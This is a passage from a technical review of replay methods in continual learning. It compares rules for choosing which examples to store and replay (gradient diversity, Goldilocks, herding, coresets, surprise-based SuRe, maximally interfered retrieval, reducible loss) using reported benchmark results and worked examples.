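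One solution uses a different loss for each half of the batch. For new images, the softmax includes only the classes in the incoming batch, so training on an image of the digit 2 no longer lowers the scores for the earlier digits 0 and 1. For replayed images, it includes every class seen so far. The network learns to separate new classes from old ones through replay, once some of the new images have entered the buffer. In a single pass over Split CIFAR-100, this asymmetric loss raised final accuracy from 19.8% to 25.8% without extra computation.

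Buzzega and colleagues combined five changes to ordinary replay, adding them one at a time. These are the final accuracies with a buffer of 200:

| Change added | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replay) | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Fresh augmentation at each replay | 44.8% | 13.9% |
| Bias correction | 49.3% | 17.7% |
| Learning rate that falls throughout training | 51.0% | 20.3% |
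| Reservoir sampling that evicts from the largest class | 52.8% | 20.6% |
| Preference for evicting images with low loss | 59.2% | 21.3% |

With 1,000 stored images, the five additions together raised accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 from 31.4% to 71.0%. Training on all the data at once reached 92.1%. The gain attributed to each addition depends on the order in which they were added, so the last row doesn't show what a preference for hard examples would achieve by itself. *EARL*, a 2026 journal paper from the same university group by Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, addresses a different problem, wrongly labeled images in the buffer.

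### Unequal forgetting with equal storage

Giving every old task the same number of buffer slots is a sensible default. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (Merlin, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2022) compared equal division with seven unequal divisions on Split MNIST, and equal division did best overall. With 100 slots it reached 82.4%, against 73.6% when the buffer favoured recent tasks and 72.8% when it favoured old ones.

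Storing the same share of each old class does not make a model forget them equally, though. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, examined 1,200 training steps, each adding a group of new classes from CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. The buffer kept between 8% and 40% of the images from every old class, with the same share for each. They measured a class's forgetting as the fraction of its original accuracy that it lost. On average, the gap between the most and least forgotten class was about 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet. The more forgotten half of the classes lost about a quarter more of their accuracy than the other half.

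To explain the differences, Tamajo and colleagues start from g_c, the gradient of the loss on all the original training images of an old class c. For any other gradient v, they define its interference with the class as

I_c(v) = −(v · g_c) / |g_c|

A positive value means that a training step using v works against class c. They add up three kinds of interference over the course of training, using only the last layer's weights to save computation:

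- **Self-induced interference** comes from the gradient on the class's stored images minus g_c, so it measures how badly the stored images stand in for the full class.
- **Cross-class interference** comes from the same mismatch in all the other old classes.
- **New-class interference** comes from the new images' gradient on the weights that compute the score for c.

Memorisation affects the first of these. Once the network has memorised a class's stored images, their gradient is about zero, so the mismatch is about −g_c and the interference is about |g_c|. The network could still improve on the class as a whole, but replay provides almost none of the correction needed.

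Self-induced interference predicted which classes the network would forget most, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny ImageNet. Using all three measures together raised the correlation to 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.72 to 0.77, respectively. An earlier explanation, that the network forgets the old classes that start out most similar to the new ones, predicted forgetting much less well at later steps, with a correlation of 0.25 on Tiny ImageNet.

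How much an old class suffers depends partly on which new classes arrive, not only on how hard the old class is. Tamajo and colleagues repeated some steps with the same buffer, random seed and starting weights but different new classes. An old class's self-induced interference tended to be higher in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more. Giving vulnerable classes more buffer slots would therefore require knowing which classes will arrive next. The measures also require all of the old data, so they are useful for diagnosis but not for deciding what to store.

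### The drop at task switches

Most tests measure accuracy at the end of each task, so they miss a large temporary loss. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update. On a sequence of 20 image tasks, ordinary replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy that each old task reached after the network had learned it averaged only 0.5%. At some point, the network had lost almost all its accuracy on a typical old task, then recovered part of it. De Lange and colleagues named this the stability gap. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the average low point was 3.6%, because the deepest drops are brief.

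Imbalanced gradients at the start of a task cause at least part of the stability gap, since the old examples contribute almost no gradient until their loss has risen. Choosing better examples to store cannot remove the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), the drop in performance appears even when the network replays all the old data, and in *Chunking* (2023) it appears even when the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) also found it in agents that learn from rewards, in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

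Changing the training objective gradually does reduce the temporary drop in performance. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), examples from a new task start with a weight of zero and gain weight over time, which makes the drop much smaller. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) notes that with small buffers the drop is difficult to separate from lasting forgetting, because the network never fully recovers. For a system that people use while it learns, the lowest score during training may matter more than the final score.

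### Training from scratch on the buffer

If the network memorises its buffer anyway, it is unclear what the rest of the training adds. GDumb, a baseline that Prabhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, omits the rest and beat many continual learning methods. *FETCH* (2024) describes how it works. GDumb stores examples as they arrive and, once the buffer is full, removes examples from the largest class to make room for new classes. It then trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone.

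Caccia and colleagues compared it with replay on a single pass over Split CIFAR-10:

| Stored images per class | Ordinary replay | Replay with augmentation | Asymmetric loss with augmentation | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 28.4% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 26.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% | 45.8% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 61.3% |

They write that GDumb's advantage over ordinary replay disappears once replay also uses augmentation, but in their own results it only shrinks. GDumb needs up to 50 times the computation of replay to reach its accuracy, and it has no usable model until the end. Still, in this setting sequential training gives no improvement over training on the buffer alone, and with 100 images per class it lowers accuracy.

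The single pass probably explains much of this. A network that saw all 50,000 images once in shuffled order reached only 62.7%, slightly more than GDumb reached with 1,000. When Merlin and colleagues allowed 50 passes over each task, GDumb was ineffective on Split CIFAR-10 and ordinary replay did better with large buffers. On Split MNIST, GDumb came close to replay with large buffers and took far less time. Sequential training therefore seems to add little unless the network has time to learn from each task. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) is consistent with this, since fixed random features of the raw pixels beat the features that networks learned in a single pass.

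### A buffer of only hard examples

A network should overfit a buffer of hard examples more than a random buffer of the same size. It can fit a typical image of a 4 with features that most 4s share, but to fit an odd one it may need features specific to that image. In that case, memorising a buffer of odd 4s does little to help it recognise other 4s. Choosing hard examples at each draw from the buffer also concentrates replay on a few images.

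Verwimp and colleagues measured this concentration for the method of Aljundi and colleagues, which replays the examples whose loss the next update would increase most. About 10% of the buffer supplied 75% of the replays, so those images were replayed roughly 7.5 times as often as they would be under random sampling. Verwimp and colleagues think this risks further overfitting but could also help, because the loss on these images rises sooner as the network nears the edge of the valley, which may keep the weights further from it.

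The last row of the results from Buzzega and colleagues is also evidence against a simple verdict. Their rule tends to keep images with a high loss, yet they introduced it to reduce overfitting. It updates an image's loss at every replay, so an image that the network has memorised becomes likely to be evicted. A buffer that keeps images because they were hard when they arrived can hold on to them after the network has memorised them.

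A direct test would give two networks buffers of the same size, one filled with hard examples and the other with random ones, and compare the networks' gaps between accuracy on stored images and on test images. None of these experiments did that. GDumb's procedure would suit the test because only the stored examples would differ between the networks. *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) already uses it to compare storage rules.

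## Choosing which examples to store

Comparisons of final accuracy come close to that test. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, gave image classifiers a buffer of 500 images and taught them the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time. The networks finished at 22.1% accuracy with reservoir sampling, 17.3% when the buffer held the images they had learned last, and 25.9% when it held the images they had learned first. With language models, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *SuRe*, where storing the text on which the model had the highest loss beat reservoir sampling. The two groups scored difficulty differently, and the score determines which examples count as hard.

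### Six ways to score an example

In the formulas below, E is the number of training epochs and p_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. The features φ(x) are the last hidden layer's outputs for an image x, and μ is their average over a class. g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i.

| Measure | Formula | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | (1/E) · (number of epochs after which the network classifies x correctly) | High values: examples learned early |
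| Entropy | −Σ_c p_c log p_c | High values: examples the network is unsure about |
| Surprise | −(1/T) Σ_t log p(token t, given the earlier tokens), for a text of T tokens | High values: text the model finds improbable |
| Closeness to the class mean (herding) | Distance between φ(x) and μ | Low values: typical members of the class |
| Memorisation score | P(correct after training with x) − P(correct after training without x) | High values: examples the network gets right only by training on them |
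| Gradient diversity (GSS) | Σ_i,j cos(g_i, g_j) over the whole buffer | Low values: a buffer of examples unlike each other |

Learning speed takes almost no extra computation to measure, because training computes the predictions anyway. If the digit classifier trains for ten epochs and gets a certain 4 right from the second epoch on, the learning speed of that 4 is 0.9. The measure needs several epochs, so it doesn't work when each example arrives only once. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) earlier counted how often a network goes from classifying an example correctly to classifying it wrongly. They found that some examples switch often and others never do, even in ordinary training on a single task.

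Entropy and surprise can rank the same example very differently. Suppose an image has the label 1, and the network gives class 0 a probability of 0.99 and class 1 a probability of 0.01. The surprise, which is the loss on the label, is 4.6. The entropy is only 0.06, because nearly all the probability is on one class. Choosing the images with the highest loss would therefore put this one in the buffer, while choosing by entropy would leave it out.

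Herding picks images one at a time, keeping the average of their features as close as possible to the class mean μ. It therefore tends to store typical images rather than hard ones.

The memorisation score comes from Vitaly Feldman's work on why networks memorise. It is high for a 4 of a very rare shape, or for an image with a wrong label, since nothing else in the data would lead the network to the given answer. To compute it, Kozal and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random half of the data, and compared the networks that had trained on an image with those that had not. This is far too slow to do during continual learning, so they replaced the score with the training step after which the network always classifies the image correctly. This proxy correlates only moderately with the real score. It also differs from learning speed. A 4 that the network classifies correctly in every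 epoch but the eighth of ten has a learning speed of 0.9, but the proxy counts it as learned only in the ninth.

### Gradient diversity

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, score the buffer as a whole. (Aljundi's method of replaying the most disturbed examples, also from 2019, is separate.) They start from the requirement that a training step on new data should not raise the loss on any old example. If g is the gradient on the new data and g_i is the gradient on old example i, this means g · g_i ≥ 0 for every i. Each old example rules out half of all possible directions for g, and the remaining directions form a cone. A buffer holds only some of the old examples, so it rules out fewer directions and leaves a wider cone, and the best buffer is the one that leaves the narrowest cone.

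Suppose a model has two weights, and three old examples have gradients pointing at 0°, 30° and 100°. Together they limit the cone of allowed update directions to between 10° and 90°. A buffer with the examples at 0° and 100° gives the same cone, so storing the one at 30° adds no constraint. A buffer with the examples at 0° and 30° allows everything from −60° to 90°, and nearly half of those directions would raise the loss on the example at 100°.

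In a real network the size of the cone is very hard to compute. Aljundi and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the cosines between the stored gradients, which is the same as making their directions vary as much as possible. In simulations with random vectors, this sum rose and fell with the size of the cone. They also give a cheaper greedy version:

1. Compare the new example's gradient with those of ten random stored examples. Its score c is the highest cosine plus one.
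2. If the buffer is full and c is 1 or more, discard the new example. It gets a chance only if its gradient points away from all ten.
3. Otherwise draw a stored example, with probability proportional to its own score C.
4. Replace it with probability C/(C + c). If C is 1.5 and c is 0.5, this is 75%.

When digit classes arrived two at a time and the buffer had 300 slots, the greedy version reached 82.6% accuracy and random storage reached 37.5%. But the random rule redrew the buffer from its old contents and each new batch, rather than using reservoir sampling, so recent data crowded out the rest. In the CIFAR-10 test, 849 of the 1,000 slots ended up holding images from the last task, and 24 held images from the first three tasks combined.

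The comparison with reservoir sampling is fairer. Aljundi and colleagues used streams in which one pair of digits had ten times as many images as each other pair, and the greedy version averaged 78.0%, against 69.1% for reservoir sampling. Reservoir sampling performs worst on such streams, and reserving slots for each class would also help, so the result is not clear evidence for gradient diversity in particular.

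GSS compares gradients by their cosine, which ignores their length, so it doesn't favor examples with large gradients and isn't really a rule for storing hard examples. However, an example with an unusual gradient is often odd, and a wrong label can make a gradient very unusual. Aljundi and colleagues assume there are no outliers.

### Late-learned images go first

The simplest argument for storing hard examples is that the network will forget them first. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) confirmed this in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*. They trained ten networks on half of the CIFAR-100 classes for 100 epochs and then on the other half for another 100, with no replay. The networks mostly remembered the test images they had learned quickly and forgot the ones they had learned slowly, many of them as soon as the second task began.

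The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered an image was 0.995. This overstates how well learning speed predicts whether networks will remember a single image, because Hacohen and Tuytelaars first grouped images that a similar share of networks remembered and then averaged the speeds within each group. With random buffers of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 images, the networks still forgot slow-learned images first, but larger buffers let them remember gradually slower-learned ones. Wider and deeper networks had a similar effect.

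It would seem to follow that the buffer should hold the slowest images. Hacohen and Tuytelaars draw a different conclusion. The network will probably remember the fastest-learned images without help, and it will probably lose the slowest even with help, so neither kind deserves a slot. Their method, Goldilocks, does the following for each task:

1. After every epoch, record whether the network classifies each training image correctly.
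2. At the end of the task, average these records to get each image's learning speed.
3. Remove the fastest q% and the slowest s% of the images.
4. Fill the buffer at random from the rest.

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) call the method Speed-Based Sampling in the ICML version of their paper, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*.

The 2024 version compares Goldilocks with other storage rules on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into two tasks. Buffers held 1,000 or 10,000 images, which is 4% or 40% of a task. The networks received the task identity at test time, which explains the high accuracies:

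| Storage rule | CIFAR-10, 4% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 4% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Highest entropy | 84.4% | 94.6% | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| GSS | 85.3% | 95.6% | 64.2% | 80.1% |
| Herding | 88.4% | 94.5% | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Goldilocks | 89.0% | 96.0% | 71.5% | 80.6% |

Goldilocks scored best in all four columns, but the CIFAR-100 results are noisy. With the 4% buffer on CIFAR-100, the standard errors for random storage, herding and Goldilocks are between 7.3 and 9.5 points, so Goldilocks's 2.5-point lead over random storage is weak evidence that it works better. On CIFAR-10, the standard errors are mostly around 0.1 points, and Goldilocks's gains of 1.3 and 1.0 points over random storage are real but modest. Storing the images with the highest entropy was worse than random storage in all four columns.

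Goldilocks also has two settings, q and s, that must be tuned before future tasks arrive. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found that the best values for a first task hardly changed whether the next task was to learn other classes, identify rotations of the same images, or fit randomly labeled images. One can therefore tune q and s by using rotated copies of the current images as a stand-in for the next task. This is in slight tension with Tamajo and colleagues' finding that the damage to an old class depends on which new classes arrive. Both findings can be right, since the best overall mix of easy and hard images could stay the same while the classes that suffer most change.

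### Why the best mix depends on buffer size

Hacohen and Tuytelaars write that small buffers do best with a bias toward quickly learned images, but several of their figure captions state the opposite. Their CIFAR-10 results support the text. Compared with random storage, herding, which favours typical images, scored 0.7 points higher with the small buffer and 0.5 lower with the large one, while GSS scored 2.4 points lower with the small buffer and 0.5 higher with the large one. They attribute the GSS result to a preference for slow-learned images with large gradients, but the GSS formula cancels the length of the gradients. More likely, GSS selects slow-learned images because their gradients point in unusual directions. Separate experiments by Kozal and colleagues also support storing easy images in small buffers, so the captions are probably mistaken.

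An invented class shows why size matters. Of its 1,000 images, 700 look much alike, 200 belong to four rarer types of 50 images each, and 100 are one-offs that resemble nothing else. Suppose the network keeps a whole type if the buffer contains at least one image of it, and that storing a one-off protects only that image. The table shows how many of the 1,000 images the network keeps, on average, under four storage rules. The "trimmed" rule is a crude version of Goldilocks that discards 500 of the typical images and all the one-offs, then draws at random from the rest.

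| Slots for the class | Typical images only | Random | Trimmed | One-offs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 500 | 375 | 1 |
| 5 | 700 | 744 | 776 | 5 |
| 20 | 700 | 830 | 886 | 20 |

With one slot, a typical image is the best choice. With five, the buffer almost certainly includes a typical image already, so another adds almost nothing, and a rule that leaves more room for rarer types does better. Storing only the hardest images is a bad choice at every size, because each of them represents only itself. Real networks do not keep or lose a type all at once, and the buffer sizes at which one rule overtakes another will differ in real data. Buffers called small also differ in how many images they hold per class. The 4% buffer for CIFAR-10 held 200 images for each old class, while the buffer of 500 that Kozal and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 had room for five per class.

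Kozal and colleagues saw a similar change as they enlarged the buffer on CIFAR-100. Here "easiest" and "middle" refer to their proxy for the memorisation score:

| Buffer | Easiest images | Middle images | Middle images, with 10% of the space for the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| 5,000 | 52.6% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 20,000 | 64.8% | 64.6% | 64.9% |

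Storing the easiest images gave a clear advantage with 2,000 buffer slots and none with 5,000 or more. Kozal and colleagues conclude that images with high memorisation scores matter more as the buffer grows, and that they are needed to come close to the performance of training on all the data. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because reserving a tenth of the buffer for the hardest images gained at most 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. The results do establish that hard images stop doing harm once the buffer is large.

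The evidence that storing hard examples does harm in small buffers, however, is strong. On CIFAR-10 with 500 slots, storing the hardest images cut accuracy from 55.2% with reservoir sampling to 41.2%, while storing the easiest made no measurable difference. The pattern on CIFAR-100 also held with a different training method. With the asymmetric loss of Caccia and colleagues, accuracy was 36.8% with the method's usual storage, 40.0% with the easiest images and 33.2% with the hardest.

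An image's difficulty can also change with the number of classes the network learns. Kozal and colleagues trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and scored the images from the first ten classes. The scores were lower when the network had fewer classes to learn. They suggest that a network with only a few classes can fit its features closely to them, while one with many classes needs more general features, which leave more odd images to memorise. Because the number of classes keeps growing in class-incremental learning, a score from the time of storage may understate how hard the image will be later. They also tracked high-scoring images through a sequence of ten tasks. With a buffer of 500, accuracy on these images dropped sharply within two further tasks, but it stayed high when the network could train on all the past data.

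### Coresets

Instead of deciding in advance that easy or hard examples are best, one can search for the subset that works. A coreset is a small subset, often with a weight on each example, that gives nearly the same model after training as the full dataset would. Bilevel methods state this as two nested problems:

choose S to minimise L_all(θ(S)), where θ(S) = the weights that minimise the loss on S

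Here L_all is the loss on all the data of the current task, and S can contain no more examples than there are free slots. The inner problem trains a network on a candidate subset, and the outer problem changes the subset to lower that network's loss on the rest. GSS is similar, but it aims to preserve the constraints that old examples place on the next update, not the result of training on them.

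The search is expensive, because each change to the subset changes the network that the inner problem produces. In practice a much smaller network stands in for the real one. Kozal and colleagues tested two bilevel methods with a stand-in of two convolutional layers, again with 500 slots:

| Storage rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 55.2% | 22.1% | 6.4% |
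| Bilevel coreset (BCSR) | 55.8% | 22.8% | 6.7% |
| Probabilistic bilevel coreset (PBCS) | 55.2% | 23.1% | 6.9% |
| Easiest images | 56.0% | 25.9% | 7.9% |

The coreset methods gained about a point at most, roughly the spread between runs, and keeping the images that the network learned first did better. A stronger stand-in network might narrow the difference. But the coreset methods choose images that suit the current task, and the nested problem doesn't account for later tasks or how often the network will replay the chosen images.

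### Storing the most surprising text

Hazard and colleagues found that storing the hardest examples helps, with difficulty measured as average surprise per token. Their rule, SuRe, computes this for every sequence in a new dataset before the model trains on it, and stores the sequences with the highest values. It divides the buffer equally among tasks, so with 300 slots each task has 150 after two tasks and 20 after fifteen. Ranking by total surprise instead, which favours long texts, lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 72.8%.

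Their main tests use T5-Large, a language model from Google. They freeze the model and train only small added matrices called LoRA adapters. One benchmark has four text classification datasets, such as news topics and product reviews, and the other has fifteen datasets, most of them with 1,000 training examples. The model trains on the datasets one after another, with a single pass over each. The final accuracies, averaged over three task orders, were:

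| Method | 4 datasets | 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| Most surprising sequences | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Reservoir sampling, with slow adapters | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| Most surprising sequences, with slow adapters | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Training on all datasets together | 80.0% | 76.3% |

The slow adapters are a second copy of the trained adapters that is not trained directly. After each training step, the slow adapters move a small fraction of the way toward the trained ones, and the model uses only the slow adapters to answer. This smoothing helped about as much as the choice of sequences did.

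On four datasets, choosing examples by surprise raised final accuracy by only 0.3 points but cut forgetting from 3.9 points to 1.0. Hazard and colleagues calculate forgetting by subtracting final accuracy from an earlier average accuracy, and most of the improvement came from that earlier average falling from 80.8% to 78.2%. With fifteen datasets, both final accuracy and the earlier average rose.

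Reservoir sampling is also a weak opponent in this comparison, because it does not give each task an equal share. Hazard and colleagues therefore tested a random buffer with equal shares too. These are the results on fifteen datasets, without slow adapters, with one replayed sequence for every four new ones:

| Buffer | Reservoir sampling | Random, equal shares | Most surprising, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
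| 150 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 500 | 69.1% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Most of the advantage over reservoir sampling comes from the equal shares and from adding sequences only at the end of each task. Choosing surprising sequences adds 0.7 to 1.5 points with 300 or more slots and nothing with 150. This resembles the pattern for images, where hard examples also help more in a larger buffer. These are averages over nine runs without error bars, so the smaller gains could be noise. A variant that stored the surprising sequences before training on their task beat the random buffer at 150 slots, with 72.3%, but fell slightly behind it at 500.

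When Hazard and colleagues computed surprise on the label alone, accuracy dropped to 64.9% on four datasets and 61.2% on fifteen, far below reservoir sampling. They attribute this to labels being only a word or two long, so that the buffer fills with the classes the model finds most improbable and other classes never enter it. This result connects SuRe to the image experiments. An image classifier predicts only the label, so storing the images with the highest loss is the same as selecting by label-only surprise. The version of SuRe that works scores whole sequences, so it largely measures how unusual the text is rather than how hard it is to classify.

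Hazard and colleagues' theoretical argument for storing high-loss sequences does not support that choice, so the case for selecting by surprise has to rest on the experiments. They bound forgetting by a sum of terms, one of which grows with the largest gap, over nearby weights, between the average loss on past data and the average loss on the buffer. They write that high-loss sequences reduce this gap because they contribute most to the gradient. But at the weights used to score the sequences, those with the highest loss have a higher average loss than any other subset of that size. The buffer's average loss therefore exceeds the past-data average by as much as possible for a buffer of its size, and a random buffer would usually have a smaller gap.

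Two smaller experiments with other setups give mixed support for storing surprising examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, this raised accuracy from 50.5% with ordinary replay to 68.5% on fifteen datasets, and from 65.8% to 72.3% on four. This test used one task order per benchmark and did not include a random buffer with equal shares, so part of the gain may again come from the shares. In the other experiment, the model learned to predict text from five academic fields, one after another, instead of classifying it. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.7 whether the stored sequences were surprising or random. Adding slow adapters to the surprising sequences lowered it to 11.6. The experiment did not test slow adapters with random sequences, but the adapters probably account for the improvement.

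### Why earlier tests of surprise failed

SuRe goes against earlier results. According to Hazard and colleagues, David Isele and Akansel Cosgun found in 2018 that reservoir sampling did better in reinforcement learning than other storage rules, including one that kept the most surprising experiences. Araujo and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models in 2022 (*How relevant is selective memory population in lifelong language learning?*), and storing surprising examples again did poorly.

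Giving each task an equal share of the buffer probably accounts for part of the difference. If a buffer keeps the most surprising sequences overall, tasks with unusual text can fill most of it, just as improbable classes do when the score covers only the label. Equal shares prevent this imbalance between tasks. At every buffer size in the table above, adding equal shares to random storage also improved results more than then selecting by surprise did.

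How often the model replays each stored example may matter as much. With 300 slots, 1,000 new sequences per task and one replay for every four new sequences, the model replays each stored sequence less than once per task on average. A sequence from the first task gets about a dozen replays by the end of the run, whereas an early image in Split CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 500 could get 5,000. A model can hardly overfit an odd sequence that it replays a dozen times, so the main drawback of storing hard examples may not arise. Two other results fit this explanation. When Hazard and colleagues reduced replay from one old sequence per two new ones to one per sixteen, the advantage of surprise-based over random storage grew from 0.9 to 1.7 points. When they updated each sequence's surprise at every replay, so that the buffer would drop what the model had learned, accuracy fell slightly. A similar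 update seemed to help for Buzzega and colleagues, whose networks replayed their images thousands of times.

Pretraining is a less convincing explanation. A pretrained model already knows most ordinary text, so high surprise might mark what it has left to learn. But the language model Araujo and colleagues used was also pretrained, and surprise had no advantage on the five academic fields. Focusing on hard examples also doesn't always help language models. Sanyal et al. (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, gave more weight to the easy examples when training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on new mathematics problems. Compared with standard training, the model kept 5.4% more accuracy on its pretraining datasets and lost only 0.8% on a separate mathematics test. They used no buffer, so this result concerns how to learn new data, not what to store.

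Clean data could also explain SuRe's success, but Hazard and colleagues did not vary data quality, so their experiments cannot test this. Like a high loss, high surprise can come from a wrong label, and some measures try to screen such examples out. Reducible loss, for instance, subtracts the loss of a reference model trained on separate data of the same kind, because a wrong label raises that loss too. Hazard and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Sun and colleagues that stores an example only if it is surprising and the updated model can also predict its label. *Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination* (Hurtado, 2023) presents a method that instead removes a stored image if images with different labels surround it in the network's feature space. With small buffers, this method beat both random storage and herding.

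## Choosing what to replay, how much and when

Storage rules such as SuRe and Goldilocks determine once whether an example enters the buffer, but the training program chooses which stored examples to replay at every step. An example passed over at one step can still be replayed later if the model starts to forget it, whereas a discarded example is lost. The program can also choose examples by the model's current loss on them, so the measure of difficulty need not go out of date. Reinforcement learning programs often favour experiences with large prediction errors, but most replay methods for classifiers and language models draw uniformly.

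*Non-Uniform Memory Sampling in Experience Replay* (Krutsylo, 2025) kept the buffer contents the same in every trial and compared uniform sampling with 50 randomly chosen sets of replay probabilities. At least one of the 50 significantly beat uniform sampling for every buffer size, model and dataset in the study. This shows that how examples are drawn from the buffer affects accuracy, but not which examples deserve more replay, because random probabilities contain no information about difficulty. Selecting the best of 50 also inflates the gap. Even if the probabilities made no difference and the runs varied only by chance, the best run would score about two standard deviations above the average.

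### Replaying what the next step would damage

Maximally interfered retrieval draws the examples that training on the new batch is about to harm. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, do this as follows for each batch of ten new examples:

1. Take a trial step on the new batch alone, which gives temporary weights θ′ = θ − α∇L_new(θ), where α is the learning rate.
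2. Draw 50 candidates at random from the buffer.
3. Compute each candidate's loss ℓ under both sets of weights, and score it by the rise, s(x) = ℓ(x; θ′) − ℓ(x; θ).
4. Throw away θ′ and train the original weights on the ten new examples and the ten candidates with the highest scores.

A variant replaces ℓ(x; θ) with the example's lowest recorded loss, if that is lower, so it also counts damage built up over earlier steps.

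Suppose the digit classifier is learning 9s, and the buffer holds a smudge labeled 1 and a 4 with a closed top. The trial step raises the loss on the smudge from 2.50 to 2.52 and the loss on the 4 from 0.20 to 0.90. A rule based on current loss would replay the smudge, but a rule based on interference, the increase in loss, would replay the 4. Aljundi and colleagues saw similar choices when they searched a generative model for the images whose loss would rise most. While the classifier was learning 8s and 9s, the search returned images from other classes that resembled the new ones.

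They kept reservoir sampling for storage and changed only the draw. Each network saw the data once:

| Benchmark | Stored images per class | Accuracy, random draw | Accuracy, most disturbed | Forgetting, random draw | Forgetting, most disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 50 | 82.1% | 87.6% | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 20 | 27.5% | 29.8% | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 50 | 33.1% | 40.0% | 35.4 | 30.2 |
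| Split CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.3% | 47.6% | 23.3 | 17.4 |
| MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | 100 | 24.7% | 25.2% | 23.5 | 18.0 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 was small with 20 images per class and between six and seven points with more, perhaps because a small buffer gives the rule few examples to choose from. On MiniImageNet, forgetting fell by 5.5 points but final accuracy barely changed. The network must therefore have learned each task less well initially, which accounts for part of the drop in forgetting. In the linear model, replaying only the most disturbed example can damage its neighbours. These results show no sign of such harm, possibly because ten examples per step cover more of the old tasks than one does.

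### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Drawing the examples with the highest current loss favours wrong labels, just as storing them does. Reducible loss corrects for this with a reference model that has learned data of the same kind:

ρ(x) = ℓ(x; current model) − ℓ(x; reference model)

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, developed a method for speeding up ordinary training on plentiful data, not for continual learning. At each step, it draws a large random batch and trains only on the tenth with the highest reducible loss.

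The formula comes from a more direct goal, which is to train on the example that would most improve predictions on a held-out dataset H. Testing every candidate would take a training step for each, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Learning an example helps predict H exactly as much as learning H helps predict the example's label:

log p(H | D, x) − log p(H | D) = ℓ(x | D) − ℓ(x | D, H)

Here D is the data learned so far. Ordinary networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and retraining the second model after every step would take too much computation, so Mindermann and colleagues train one small reference model on H alone and never update it. In a test on digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from a version that stays closer to the exact formula but needs far more computation.

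The table illustrates the subtraction with four invented images from the digit classifier's buffer. Its last column assumes that the reference model trained on these images and memorised them, giving each image's label a probability of 0.99.

| Stored image | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss | Reducible loss, reference memorised the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known: a neat 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
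| Forgotten: an ordinary 4 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| Rare: a 4 in an unusual style | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| Mislabelled: a 0 labeled 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.00 | 4.60 |

Current loss ranks the mislabelled image first and the forgotten 4 third. Reducible loss ranks the forgotten 4 first and the mislabelled image last, because a model that has learned what 0s look like also gives the image's label, 1, a probability of 0.01. The rare 4 ranks below the ordinary one because other images provide little information about it.

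The subtraction fails if the reference model has memorised the stored labels, including the wrong ones. Its loss is then close to zero on every stored image, so the examples rank the same as they would by current loss. Mindermann and colleagues avoid this by scoring only examples that the reference model hasn't trained on. When they have no spare data, they train two reference models, each on half the data, and use each one to score the other's half. In continual learning, the obvious reference is a copy of the model saved at the end of the old task, but that copy has trained on the stored examples, sometimes many times.

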